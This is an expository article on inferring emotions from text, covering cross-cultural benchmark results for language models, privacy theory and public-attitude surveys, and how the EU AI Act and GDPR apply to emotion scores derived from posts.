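Belay and colleagues recommend giving a model some cultural context by adding a simple sentence to the prompt, such as "You live in Ethiopia." They report in their text that this raised GPT-4's accuracy in Hindi by 21 percentage points, but their tables show an accuracy of 0.40 with the country's name and 0.41 without it. They also report a gain of 9 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Amharic, where the tables show a loss of 4.

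According to the tables, when the questions were in the local language, naming the country changed the accuracy of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash by −4 to +7 points. The average gain was 1 or 2 points. The largest gains were in German, where simply answering "neutral" more often would have raised accuracy.

Switching the whole question into English had a larger effect in some cases. GPT-4's accuracy on the Ethiopian labels was 0.54 in English and 0.29 in Amharic, even though the prompt named the country both times. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.51 in both languages. GPT-4 could evidently predict Ethiopian reactions better than its Amharic answers showed, so its low score in Amharic was largely due to poor coverage of the language.

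### A benchmark made of disagreements

Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Tears or Cheers?*, concentrated on situations where reactions are likely to differ between cultures. Their benchmark, CEDAR, covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili, and has 14 emotion labels. An example is a scene with white lanterns, which suggest mourning in East Asia but may look peaceful or festive to people elsewhere. The researchers built the text-only part in five steps:

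1. GPT-4.5 turned descriptions of customs and everyday events into about 42,000 short scenarios, each with a question about how the person in it felt.
2. Another model rewrote the scenarios to remove explicit emotion words.
3. GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions in each language. The researchers discarded scenarios for which the models' majority answer was the same in every language. After this and some other filters, about 7,000 remained.
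4. From each group of similar scenarios, they kept the one whose answers differed most between languages in pleasantness and arousal. This left 1,166 scenarios.
5. At least five native speakers of each language labelled every scenario, and the majority answer became the correct one for that language.

Dai and colleagues tested 17 models on the result. These are the accuracies of four of the strongest on the text-only scenarios, with the average taken over all seven languages:

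| | English | Spanish | Swahili | Japanese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 53.0% | 46.5% | 36.3% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 44.6% | 50.4% | 43.0% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.2% | 52.9% | 38.1% | 37.2% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | 33.6% | 38.3% | 29.6% | 44.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best English score of any model but was right less than half as often in Japanese. A shortage of text can't easily explain this, since Claude did better in Swahili than in Japanese or Spanish, which both have far more text. The Japanese scenarios were less difficult for people than for Claude. When two more native speakers labelled a sample of 100 scenarios in each language, their average F1 was 0.75 in Japanese and 0.81 in English.

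Part of the Japanese gap comes from embarrassment and sadness. Japanese speakers chose one of these two emotions for 34% of the scenarios, while English speakers did so for 20%. Most models gave these labels in Japanese about 20 percentage points less often than people did. Social norms may make embarrassment a more common reaction in Japan. The Japanese label may also cover a wider range of feelings than "embarrassment" does. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

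The scores in the table don't estimate how often a model is right about everyday text, because the researchers kept only scenarios for which the models' answers differed between languages. Suppose 100 of 600 everyday situations pass this filter, and a model is right about 47 of them. If it is also right about 400 of the 500 discarded situations, its overall accuracy is 447/600, or about 75%, but its benchmark score would be 47%. The figure of 400 is invented, and nobody measured the real one.

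The filter also used models' answers, not people's. If the models' majority answer to a scenario was joy in English and sadness in Japanese, the scenario would pass the filter even if English and Japanese speakers all said joy. The models' majority answer in Japanese would then be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash helped to choose the scenarios and then took the test, so their scores aren't fully comparable with those of the other models. The gap between Claude's English and Japanese scores still suggests a weakness worth investigating, but the size of the gap on ordinary posts is unknown.

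### Where the writer comes from

So far, the correct answer has depended on who labelled the text. Turdubaeva and Lee instead used the ISEAR survey, in which people reported their own emotions, so they could vary the writer's country and the reader's separately. They took 350 events from each of 15 countries and had six models label each event 15 times, each time as a person from a different country.

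GPT-4o's accuracy depended much more on the writer's country than on the imaginary reader's. Its average accuracy ranged from 62% for events from China to 80% for events from Austria and Malawi. When the researchers varied the reader's country, average accuracy stayed between 72% and 75%. Answering as a Chinese person raised accuracy on the Chinese events to 67%, still well below the average for most other countries.

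Turdubaeva and Lee attribute some of the models' difficulties to training data that is mainly Western. That can't fully explain them, because GPT-4o did better on events from India (78%) and Honduras (79%) than on those from Sweden (69%) or the United States (73%). Malawi and Zambia are neighbours, but their scores differed by 11 points.

All the events were described in English, many in translation, and translation quality may have differed between countries. Some groups of students may also have written fuller descriptions than others. If a description leaves out why an event was shameful, asking the model to imagine that it is Chinese won't restore the missing detail.

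### One language or country is not one culture

The studies above use language or country to stand for culture, because both are easy to record. Dai and colleagues recruited annotators by native language, so the "Spanish" annotators in their benchmark could be from Madrid, Lima or Los Angeles. Belay and colleagues recruited by country, but included only one language per country. Amharic speakers represented Ethiopia, although people there also speak Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, all of which have separate datasets in the SemEval competition.

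Datasets that separate varieties of a language can show different results for each. The best competition system scored 0.68 in Brazilian Portuguese and 0.55 in Mozambican Portuguese. The Mozambican texts include news as well as social media posts, so language variety doesn't explain the whole gap. But a developer who tested only on Brazilian posts and advertised support for "Portuguese" would be overstating what the system can do. Dialects within one country can cause similar errors, as African American Vernacular English does.

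Models may also underestimate how much people within a culture differ from each other. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 participants in an earlier study of European Americans and Latin Americans. The participants had rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. The models answered the same questions 190 times each, as a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile.

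To measure how varied the answers were, the researchers calculated the effective number of ratings used:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

pᵢ is the share of answers that gave rating i. N ranges from 1, when everyone gives the same rating, to 6, when all six ratings are equally common. For the United States, N was 4.9 for people but averaged 2.8 for the models. For Mexico, it was 5.3 for people and 3.3 for the models. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, did not consistently bring the models closer to the human results.

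The models were also wrong about European Americans, who are presumably better represented in their training data. The human study distinguished emotions that bring people closer, such as friendly feelings, from those that assert the individual, such as pride. Overall, Latin Americans expressed the first kind more strongly, and European Americans the second. All six models favoured the first kind for both populations. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training chatbots to be agreeable.

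For Mexican and Chilean personas, the models' answers were closer to the human pattern when the questions were in English instead of Spanish. Asking in a culture's language therefore doesn't guarantee answers typical of that culture, even when the language, like Spanish, is not low-resource.

This study tested how models portray people's emotions, not how well they label posts. Its results matter most to people who use models to imitate survey participants or annotators. Asking a model to label a post "as a Mexican" 100 times may produce much less disagreement than asking 100 Mexicans, which would make the label look more certain than it is.

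### How much emotions have in common

Universalists hold that at least some emotions are part of human biology and that people everywhere express them in similar ways. Ekman's studies of facial expressions made this view influential, though later research has challenged their results. Constructionists such as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argue that people construct emotions from concepts they learn, so emotions can differ between cultures. If the universalists are right, a classifier trained on English text should work for other languages and cultures with little more than translation.

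Some evidence does support a shared structure. Ries and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Jackson and colleagues examined colexification, the use of a single word for two concepts, in 2,474 languages. The Spanish "pueblo", for example, means both "people" and "village". When a language uses one word for two emotions, this suggests that its speakers see those emotions as related. The pleasantness and arousal of emotions helped explain these relations across the world, though the relations also differed between language families.

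Ries and colleagues found a similar mixture of shared and local patterns in language models. Words for "happy" and "grateful" in English, Spanish, French and Chinese fell into the same cluster, and other translations clustered together much more often than expected by chance. This is weaker evidence about people, because the models may have learned some of these connections from translated text.

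The competition results also suggest that Hindi speakers don't express emotions in a completely different way from speakers of other languages. The best Hindi system given training examples only in other languages scored 0.92, almost the same as the best one that also had Hindi examples. But the underlying language models had probably already been trained on a lot of Hindi text, and the test sentences were unusually clear.

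Pleasantness seems to carry over between cultures better than specific emotions do. In Turdubaeva and Lee's tests, every model scored above 0.93 (F1) for joy, but only 0.37 to 0.65 for disgust. Joy was the only positive emotion among the seven, so a model could identify it just by recognising that something good had happened. Likewise, GPT-4's accuracy on the Indian questions in CuLEmo rose from 0.40 to 0.62 when the researchers merged the labels into positive, negative and neutral, though some of that improvement came from guessing being easier with fewer labels.

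These findings don't show whether the similarities come from biology. People in most places lose relatives, fall in love and worry about money, and similar experiences could lead them to develop similar concepts. Differences in expression don't refute the universalist view either. Ekman held that emotions are universal but also argued that display rules govern who shows them and when.

The dispute matters less than one might expect for software that reads text, because its only input is what people choose to write. Universalists and constructionists can agree that a newly promoted person might announce the news with ten exclamation marks in one place and call the promotion undeserved in another. A classifier trained elsewhere may correctly treat a promotion as good news, but it needs examples labelled by local readers, or by the writers themselves, to learn whether "I don't deserve this"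 expresses modesty or distress.

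## What people expect when their emotions are inferred

Someone might announce a promotion by posting "I don't deserve this." A classifier that labels the post "distress" adds a claim about the writer that the writer never made. Whether or not the label is correct, a company can store, search and sell it separately from the post.

People often describe what happened and leave readers to work out the feeling. Casel, Heindl and Klinger (2021), in *Emotion Recognition under Consideration of the Emotion Component Process Model*, examined how 2,041 tweets conveyed emotion. The writers had all added a hashtag naming an emotion, so they were probably more open than most. Three quarters of the tweets evaluated an event, such as a great birthday party, but only 32% reported a feeling outside the hashtag, as in "Feelin a bit sad tonight".

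### One post on its way to an insurer

Suppose that Ana writes "Awake at 4 again. Kettle's on." on a social network where only her friends can see her posts. The network passes the text to an analytics company, which uses a classifier to give it a sadness score of 0.81 and sells the score to an insurer. Mohammad cites basing insurance premiums on inferred emotions as a use that many people would consider inappropriate.

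The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy is violated when information flows against the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient, for example, expects a doctor to discuss a symptom with a specialist, but not with the patient's boss. Privacy in this sense doesn't require secrecy, because people can share information and still expect limits on where it goes next.

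Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, list the five things that anyone applying the theory has to specify: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the conditions under which it flows, called the sharing rule here. For Ana's post, they are:

| | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information type | Sharing rule |
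|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana posts | Ana | her friends | Ana | she is awake at 4 a.m. | friends may ask how she is, but shouldn't tell a company |
| The network has the post scored | the network | the analytics company | Ana | the text of the post | terms of service that Ana accepted, probably without reading them |
| The company sells the score | the analytics company | the insurer | Ana | "sadness, 0.81" | a contract between two companies that Ana has never heard of |

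Ana is the subject throughout, but everything else changes. By the time the insurer is involved, the information is no longer something she wrote, and she isn't the one sending it. The sale clearly breaks the norms under which she told her friends she was awake.

The scoring is harder to judge. Social networks already run software over posts, for example to remove spam, and few users object. But a spam filter only classifies messages, and Ana could accept that without accepting an emotion classifier that infers her state of mind.

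One weakness of the theory is that it relies on existing norms, so a practice could come to look acceptable just because it is common. Norms also tend to reflect the expectations of whoever has the most influence, and Roemmich and Andalibi argue that norms can hide the needs of more vulnerable people. They also argue that the purpose of the flow should be added as a sixth item. One could instead write the purpose into the sharing rule ("only to treat me"), but it has to appear somewhere. For example, Ana might feel differently about a sadness score if a crisis line used it to offer her help.

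### What people said in interviews

Contextual integrity depends on what people expect, so researchers have asked them. For *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (2020), Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 US adults for an average of 106 minutes each. All had posted on social media in the past year about both good and bad personal experiences, such as a new job or the end of a relationship. The interviewers asked them to imagine that the platform had used software to infer how they felt.

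Most participants found the idea invasive or frightening. One compared emotional data to a therapist's notes, and another to having a camera in the house. Four were not entirely uncomfortable. One of them reasoned that people make assumptions about each other all the time, and another said they never posted anything very radical.

The participants disagreed about whether the purpose mattered. Some found the inference itself intrusive, however good the reason for it. Others objected mainly to particular uses. One didn't much mind the software making predictions, but would mind a lot if the predictions reached somebody with direct power over them. Another thought that less privileged people might pay more for insurance. Several found predicting a future emotion stranger than detecting a current one, partly because they couldn't predict their own feelings.

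Some participants had specific fears. One with depression worried that a platform would detect it and then show them more of the gloomy articles that people with depression tend to read. Another described someone who has recovered from an addiction and moved on, but then sees advertisements that remind them of it.

A sample of 13 people can show what kinds of concern exist, but not how common they are. Only one was a man, and most had been to college. The researchers looked for people who already posted about personal matters, so the sample also leaves out anyone who avoids such posts because of privacy concerns.

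### What surveys found

Larger surveys have found similar unease. McStay (2020), in *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life*, reports an online survey of 2,068 people, representative of the UK population, from November 2015. It asked about five uses of emotion detection: social media, billboards, games, films and voice search. Averaged over the five, the answers were:

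- 50.6% were not OK with it in any form
- 30.7% were OK with it if the data was anonymous
- 8.3% were OK with it even if the data was linked to them personally
- 10.4% didn't know

The answers hardly differed between the five uses, or by gender, social class or region. They did differ by age, and only 31.4% of people aged 18 to 24 rejected emotion detection outright. Those respondents are now around 30, and the survey can't show whether they still feel this way or whether young people are always more relaxed about it.

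In October 2021, Roemmich and Andalibi surveyed 300 US adults, representative by age, sex and race. Each person rated 56 scenarios from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable). In every scenario, a computer program detected the person's emotional state from records of their daily activities and device use. The scenarios combined two recipients (an employer or a healthcare provider), two kinds of data (speech and writing, or facial images) and 14 purposes.

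Average comfort was 32 when the recipient was an employer and 50 when it was a healthcare provider. These are the approximate averages for some of the purposes, worked out from the overall averages and the effects that the researchers report:

| Purpose | Employer | Healthcare provider |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting people at risk of harming others | 38 | 52 |
| Sharing the information with academic researchers | 35 | 50 |
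| Spotting people at risk of harming themselves | 34 | 52 |
| Inferring mental health for the group only | 34 | 48 |
| Developing a chatbot that conducts therapy | 33 | 44 |
| Diagnosing neurological disorders early | 32 | 54 |
| Inferring each individual's mental health | 28 | 47 |

The recipient mattered more than the purpose. Even the best-rated purpose at work scored lower than the worst-rated one in healthcare. The ranking of purposes also depended on the setting. Early diagnosis of neurological disorders was the most acceptable purpose for a healthcare provider but unremarkable for an employer. This fits contextual integrity well, since diagnosis is part of a doctor's job but not a manager's.

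Comfort ratings varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 32 points, and roughly 70% of the variation came from differences between people. Trust explains some of it. People whose trust in their employer's handling of sensitive information was 20 points higher tended to be about 11 points more comfortable, slightly more than the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated purposes at work. However, the trust and comfort ratings may partly measure the same attitude.

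The researchers told participants to assume that they had consented to the recording and that nobody would share the results unless the scenario said so. Many of the purposes also sounded helpful, so the average of 32 reflects attitudes to emotion inference at work under fairly favourable conditions. Many people were uncomfortable even with consent, perhaps because an employee who needs the job can't easily refuse. Because consent was the same in every scenario, the survey can't show how much difference it makes.

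The survey also asked people to describe benefits and risks in their own words. *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) analysed 395 people's answers about work. Respondents could see the promised benefits, but feared that the software would do harm in the same areas it was meant to improve. For instance, an employer might introduce it to support employees' wellbeing, but being watched might make them more anxious.

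A more recent survey, summarised in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025), covered more settings. Nazanin Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber asked nearly 600 people in the United States about 11 contexts, including social media, job interviews, border control, cars and children's toys. Healthcare was again the most acceptable, but comfort was low even there. People were especially uneasy about social media, job interviews and consumer research. They were somewhat more comfortable with software detecting happiness and surprise than other emotions.

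None of this evidence covers written text alone. McStay's question about social media described companies analysing faces and brand logos in photographs. Roemmich and Andalibi combined speech and writing in one condition, which people rated 3 to 4 points more comfortable than facial images. Andalibi and Buss asked about posts in general, and the Michigan summary compares places of use, not types of data. People may mind software reading their posts less because they chose the words, or more because they wrote them for somebody. McStay's survey and Roemmich and Andalibi's both predate ChatGPT, so they can't show whether confiding in chatbots has changed people's attitudes.

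### Minority status and mental health

Surveys give a mixed picture of whether the people with most to lose from emotion recognition are the least comfortable with it. Roemmich and Andalibi surveyed a second sample of 385 people, made up of people of colour, gender minorities, and people with current or past mental illness. This sample's average comfort was 33 for work and 50 for healthcare, almost identical to that of the representative sample.

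Some groups within the samples differed in how comfortable they were with emotion inference. Black participants were more comfortable with it in healthcare than white participants, by 11 points in the representative sample and 7 points in the second. In the second sample, Asian participants were 8 points less comfortable with it at work than white participants. The largest difference was also in that sample, where trans and non-binary participants were 15 points less comfortable with it in healthcare than men were, though that group had only 44 people.

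These figures compare people with the same level of trust and the same views on how sensitive emotional information is. If a group trusts doctors less because of how doctors have treated its members, the comparison leaves out the discomfort that comes from that distrust. The figures therefore don't show that Black patients as a whole don't mind.

The results for mental health were inconsistent. In the representative sample, people under treatment for a mental illness were 6 points more comfortable with emotion inference at work than people with no history of one. The second sample showed no such difference. People who need support may have more to gain from software that detects when they are struggling, but also more to fear from an employer finding out. These two effects could easily cancel out in an average.

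The Michigan summary describes minorities and people with disabilities as significantly less comfortable, but it also reports that people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except in contexts such as public spaces and job interviews. So "minorities" can't simply mean racial minorities here. A developer who wants to know how a group feels about a particular use will have to ask that group about it.

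### The argument that posts are public

Many posts, unlike Ana's, are visible to anyone. People often argue that nobody can complain if software analyses what they chose to publish, because strangers may already read a public tweet and judge its writer's mood, and software only does this faster. An executive at the advertising agency Havas told McStay that privacy concerns seemed doubtful, given that people keep using services with a reputation for invading privacy.

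The case for inferring emotions is strongest when doing so could help someone. If a person writes publicly that they can't go on, it seems perverse to insist that nobody may notice. Software can check far more posts than volunteers could, and a false alarm may do little harm if it leads to a kind message. Mohammad argues more generally that machines that interact with people need some ability to recognise emotions, because without it they will respond offensively or without empathy.

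The opposing view is that posting in public is not consent to emotional profiling. Making Ana's post public would change only one cell in the table above, the recipients of her original post, from her friends to everyone. The insurer would still receive a sadness score instead of a remark about a kettle, and would still get it from a company she doesn't know. The public-data argument justifies reading the post, but it needs a further step to justify producing a score and selling it.

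It also assumes that people know what may happen to their posts. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes studied what Twitter users think about researchers using their tweets. Andalibi and Buss summarise this research as showing that users don't always know what happens to their data, and that their attitudes depend on the study's topic and on whether it analyses individuals or groups. People probably know even less about emotion recognition. Georgia Tech (2025) describes workshops where people could try the technology and reports that most people don't know it exists.

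This weakens the argument from people's behaviour. Someone who doesn't know that software is scoring their moods hasn't accepted it by continuing to post. Even someone who does know may stay because their friends are there, as one of Andalibi and Buss's participants said of Facebook. *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* (Grill and Andalibi, 2022), a second analysis of the same 13 interviews, describes participants who wanted to know about emotion recognition so that they could decide whether to leave. Telling people would give them a choice, though one participant expected to be uncomfortable even after being told.

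The argument that emotion recognition can help people is harder to answer. A platform could ask users in advance whether they want it to look for signs of distress, but people in the worst state may be the least likely to have agreed, so the system could miss some of those it is meant to help. Whether asking first is worth that risk depends on how often the system is right and what happens after it flags somebody. Unlike a private message offering the writer a helpline number, an alert to an employer, the police or all of the writer's followers goes to people the writer may have had good reason not to tell. In Roemmich and Andalibi's survey, comfort with spotting the risk of self-harm was 52 for a healthcare provider and 34 for an employer.

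People object less to research on large numbers of posts. Mohammad notes that many would see no problem with studying how people express gratitude or sadness. Studies summarised by Andalibi and Buss found that people were more comfortable with researchers monitoring depression across Twitter as a whole than with assessments of individuals. Participants still had concerns about consent and how long their data would last, even though tweets are public.

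People other than privacy campaigners share some of these expectations. McStay interviewed people from emotion-detection companies, law and privacy organisations, and held a workshop where 21 participants wrote rules for the industry. They agreed that companies shouldn't collect data about emotions covertly, even when the data identifies nobody. The exceptions were mainly in advertising and retail. McStay calls this a weak consensus because companies agreed partly to avoid bad publicity, a motive that would disappear if the public stopped caring.

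### Why being right doesn't solve the problem

Suppose Ana is awake at 4 a.m. because she is depressed, and she has deliberately told only her sister. The score is then correct, and the insurer has learned her secret, which a less accurate classifier would have been less likely to reveal.

Grill and Andalibi report that several interviewees were more relaxed about emotion recognition because they thought it didn't work very well. One said, "If it's not accurate, I'm probably more okay with it." Another feared that people, especially young ones, would trust an accurate system's forecasts of their feelings and start to feel what it had predicted.

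A wrong inference can also violate privacy, because it can put pressure on people to reveal the truth. Suppose that Ana is awake because she has a new baby, and is tired but happy. The score is wrong, but the insurer will treat it as a fact about her. To correct it, she first has to find out that it exists, and then explain why she was awake, which means telling the insurer about her baby.

People in the interviews had similar worries about errors. One parent wondered what would happen if software took a snarky post about their child literally and labeled them a bad parent. Another participant imagined a system recording an emotion they had never expressed, and that record might be the only evidence in the year 2200 of how they had felt.

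Contextual integrity explains why both cases are objectionable. Whether a flow breaks the norms of its setting depends on who sends what kind of information to whom and under what rule, and none of these change if the score is wrong. Ana is also harmed by being exposed if the score is right, or misrepresented if it is wrong.

In the philosophical dissertation *Emotional Privacy*, Prégent (2026) takes the argument further by imagining emotion recognition that never makes mistakes. In one scenario, a surgeon in a bitter custody dispute arrives at work composed and ready to operate, but the hospital's monitor announces in front of colleagues that she isn't emotionally ready. Even if the reading is accurate, she can no longer keep her private troubles out of her professional life, and her colleagues start to see her calm manner as fake. Prégent argues that people depend on being able to manage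 how readable their emotions are, for instance so they can play different roles at home and at work.

People already read each other's emotions, but Prégent argues that software that made everybody's emotions readable all the time would be different in kind, not just a better reader. It would remove the room for doubt that human reading leaves. A colleague who suspects that the surgeon is upset may be wrong, may tactfully say nothing, and will probably forget.

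The reply is convincing for the imagined technology, which reads faces, voices and bodies. It applies less directly to text, because people can choose and delete their words but can't choose their pulse. A single post also often doesn't show what its writer felt, as with the dove post. The risk is greater when software combines years of someone's posts, because a pattern may show what no single post does, and the writer can't easily see it or take it back. Prégent's argument is most useful as a check on the popular assumption that the ethical problems of emotion recognition will go away once it works.

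### When nobody is identified

Companies often respond to privacy concerns by removing names. Nearly a third of McStay's respondents would accept emotion detection if the data was anonymous, but not if it was linked to them. Removing names keeps an insurer from learning about Ana individually, but it doesn't protect her from an insurer that wants to know about people like her.

Group privacy is the idea that a group can have its own claim to privacy, in addition to the claims of its members. McStay quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi: "There are very few Moby-Dicks. Most of us are sardines." Floridi's point is that most people are targeted as part of a group, even if they think they are targeted individually, so protecting them requires protecting the group.

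Dorn and colleagues found that classifiers often mistake African American Vernacular English for anger. An emotion map of Los Angeles built from tweets could therefore make the neighbourhoods where more people write in this dialect look angrier than they are. An insurer could use such a map to set prices, or a police force to plan patrols, without knowing who wrote any of the tweets.

The residents would have little defence. Even someone who has never used Twitter would pay the higher price, and residents who deleted their tweets would hardly change the neighbourhood's score. Nobody could ask to see or correct their record, because there wouldn't be one, and data protection law mostly concerns people who can be identified.

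Individual consent doesn't solve this either, because the people who agree in effect decide for those who don't. If most users of a platform let a company study their posts, the company can learn which phrases go with sadness and use them to infer sadness in the users who refused. In *New paper*, a short post about the survey article, McStay suggests thinking about "our privacy" as well as "my privacy".

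It is less clear who should speak for a group. The residents of a neighbourhood have never met to agree on what they want, and people whom software groups together, such as "people who write sad posts at night", don't know that the group exists. McStay borrows the researcher Brent Mittelstadt's suggestion of making an educated guess about what the group would value if it could assemble and act together. That is vague, and a company making the guess would have an interest in the answer. But some cases are easy, since residents are very unlikely to agree to pay more because software misunderstood their dialect.

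Surveys suggest that people are slightly more comfortable with inferences about groups than about individuals. In Roemmich and Andalibi's survey, comfort with an employer inferring mental health was 34 for groups and 28 for individuals. For healthcare providers, the difference was about a point. Half of McStay's respondents rejected emotion detection even when offered anonymity.

### What self-censorship would cost

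Many of Andalibi and Buss's participants said they would post less, write more vaguely or close their accounts if they knew a platform was inferring their emotions. Some already kept their posts vague to protect their privacy and expected to go further. These are predictions about an imagined situation, and people often put up with more than they say they will. Andalibi and Buss treat them as evidence of what people value rather than forecasts of what they will do.

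If some people did withdraw, the harm would be uneven. Someone with plenty of friends nearby can move the conversation to text messages, as one participant planned to do. Someone who is isolated, or who belongs to a group that their neighbours dislike, may have nowhere else to find people who understand, so writing less openly would mean getting less support.

Hiding feelings from a system could also defeat the purpose of looking for people in distress. Suppose that 100 people write openly about feeling desperate, and a system finds 70 of them. If 30 of the 100 start hiding their feelings because they know about the system, and it still finds 70% of the rest, it will find 49. Those 30 will also have hidden their distress from friends, who might have helped without any software. An evaluation that counts only the people a system finds would miss this loss. These numbers are invented, and nobody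 has measured the real effect.

Others might keep posting but change what they express. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) warns that once organisations measure emotions, employees may fake positivity and students may hide their confusion. Bagdon and colleagues found that people already tend to leave negative feelings out of their posts, and being scored would give them another reason to do so. A classifier trained on older, more candid posts would then label feigned cheerfulness as happiness.

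## What the law covers when emotions are inferred from text

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' anger from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban probably doesn't cover anger inferred from chat messages, because the Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data.

### Words and typing rhythm

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data means personal data, such as a facial image, that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Both definitions remain after this year's changes to the Act, as the law firm Osborne Clarke shows in its marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

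The ban in Article 5(1)(f) has broader wording. It covers AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and education, and it doesn't mention biometric data, so on its own it would seem to apply to chat messages. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) limit the ban to biometric data, to keep it consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The Act's preamble supports this reading, because it gives the risks of inferring emotions from biometric data as the reason for the ban. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could still interpret the ban more widely.

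Under the guidelines, the ban covers software that infers emotions from keystrokes but not software that infers them from the content of a text. Suppose an employee types "Fine, I'll redo it." One program reports annoyance based on the words. Another ignores the words and reports annoyance because the employee typed faster and hit the keys harder than usual. The second program uses biometric data because it measures how a person's body behaves. The typing doesn't have to be distinctive enough to identify the employee, since the Act dropped that requirement from its definition of biometric data. A program that used both words and typing rhythm would presumably fall under the ban too.

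In other respects, the European Commission reads the ban broadly. "Workplace" includes online workspaces and job interviews, and "education" includes admissions tests. The medical exception doesn't cover general wellbeing, so an employer can't use voice analysis to look for burnout in employees, even to help them, though the ban doesn't cover looking for burnout in their emails. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its annual global turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

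### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. It left the ban on inferring emotions as it was, but postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the dates that now apply:

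- 2 February 2025: the original bans, including the one on inferring emotions at work and in education
- 2 August 2026: most of the Act's other rules
- 2 December 2027: the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as managing workers

The rules that took effect in August 2026 include a duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is being used on them. This duty depends on the same definition, so it doesn't apply to a company that scores only the words of a post. Ana, who posted that she was awake at 4 a.m., would have no right under this rule to learn that software had scored her post for sadness.

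### Other rules in the Act that can apply to text

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use only when it relies on biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) therefore say that language-based AI companions are not specifically high-risk, although one that analysed the user's voice might be.

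Other entries in Annex III depend on a system's purpose, regardless of the data it uses. One covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. If Ana's insurer used her sadness score to set her health premium, the system would be high-risk even though the score came only from a sentence about a kettle. Another entry covers monitoring or evaluating workers' performance or behaviour. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet requirements, including ones on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

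The Act's ban on social scoring doesn't require biometric data either. It prohibits evaluating people over a period of time by their social behaviour or inferred personal characteristics, if the score leads to them being treated badly in an unrelated context. This last condition resembles contextual integrity. Evaluating someone by a single post is unlikely to count as "over a period of time". An insurer that raised a customer's premiums because of several years of gloomy posts would be at greater risk of breaking the ban, though this will remain uncertain until a court considers such a case.

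### When a mood becomes health data

The AI Act leaves data protection law in place, so a system outside the ban can still be illegal under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including guesses. Anyone who processes it needs one of the legal bases in Article 6, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Article 9 also forbids processing special categories of data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

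Emotions aren't on that list. "Annoyed at 3 p.m." is personal data but not health information, whereas "probably depressed" clearly concerns mental health. Many real outputs fall between the two, such as a sadness score that has stayed high for six weeks.

The main ruling on such inferences is *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) in 2022. Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, and the authorities published the declarations online. These included information about a spouse or partner, as Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but it can reveal a person's sexual orientation. The Court held that Article 9 of the GDPR also protects data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special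 Category Data"* notes that the same reasoning applies to health.

Inferring someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name is much more reliable than inferring depression from a sad post. Two later rulings weaken the argument a company could make that its scores are therefore too uncertain to reveal anything about health. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023, C-252/21), the Court said that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024, C-21/23), it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

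None of these cases involved an emotion classifier, and the Court hasn't said how probable an inference must be. If any hint of poor health were enough, almost every sad message would be health data, and ordinary email services would struggle to comply. A more workable test would be based on what the system produces and what its user does with the output. A label such as "depression risk" should count as health data even if the classifier is often wrong. So should a sadness score that an employer or insurer uses to guess who may fall ill. A one-off "sad" label probably shouldn't count if a shop only uses it to route a complaint.

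### Posts that are "manifestly made public"

One exception in Article 9 covers sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". In the *Meta* case, the Court interpreted this narrowly to mean that the person must have clearly intended to make the data available to the general public, for example by choosing a privacy setting with full knowledge of what it does. Ana's post doesn't qualify because she shared it only with friends.

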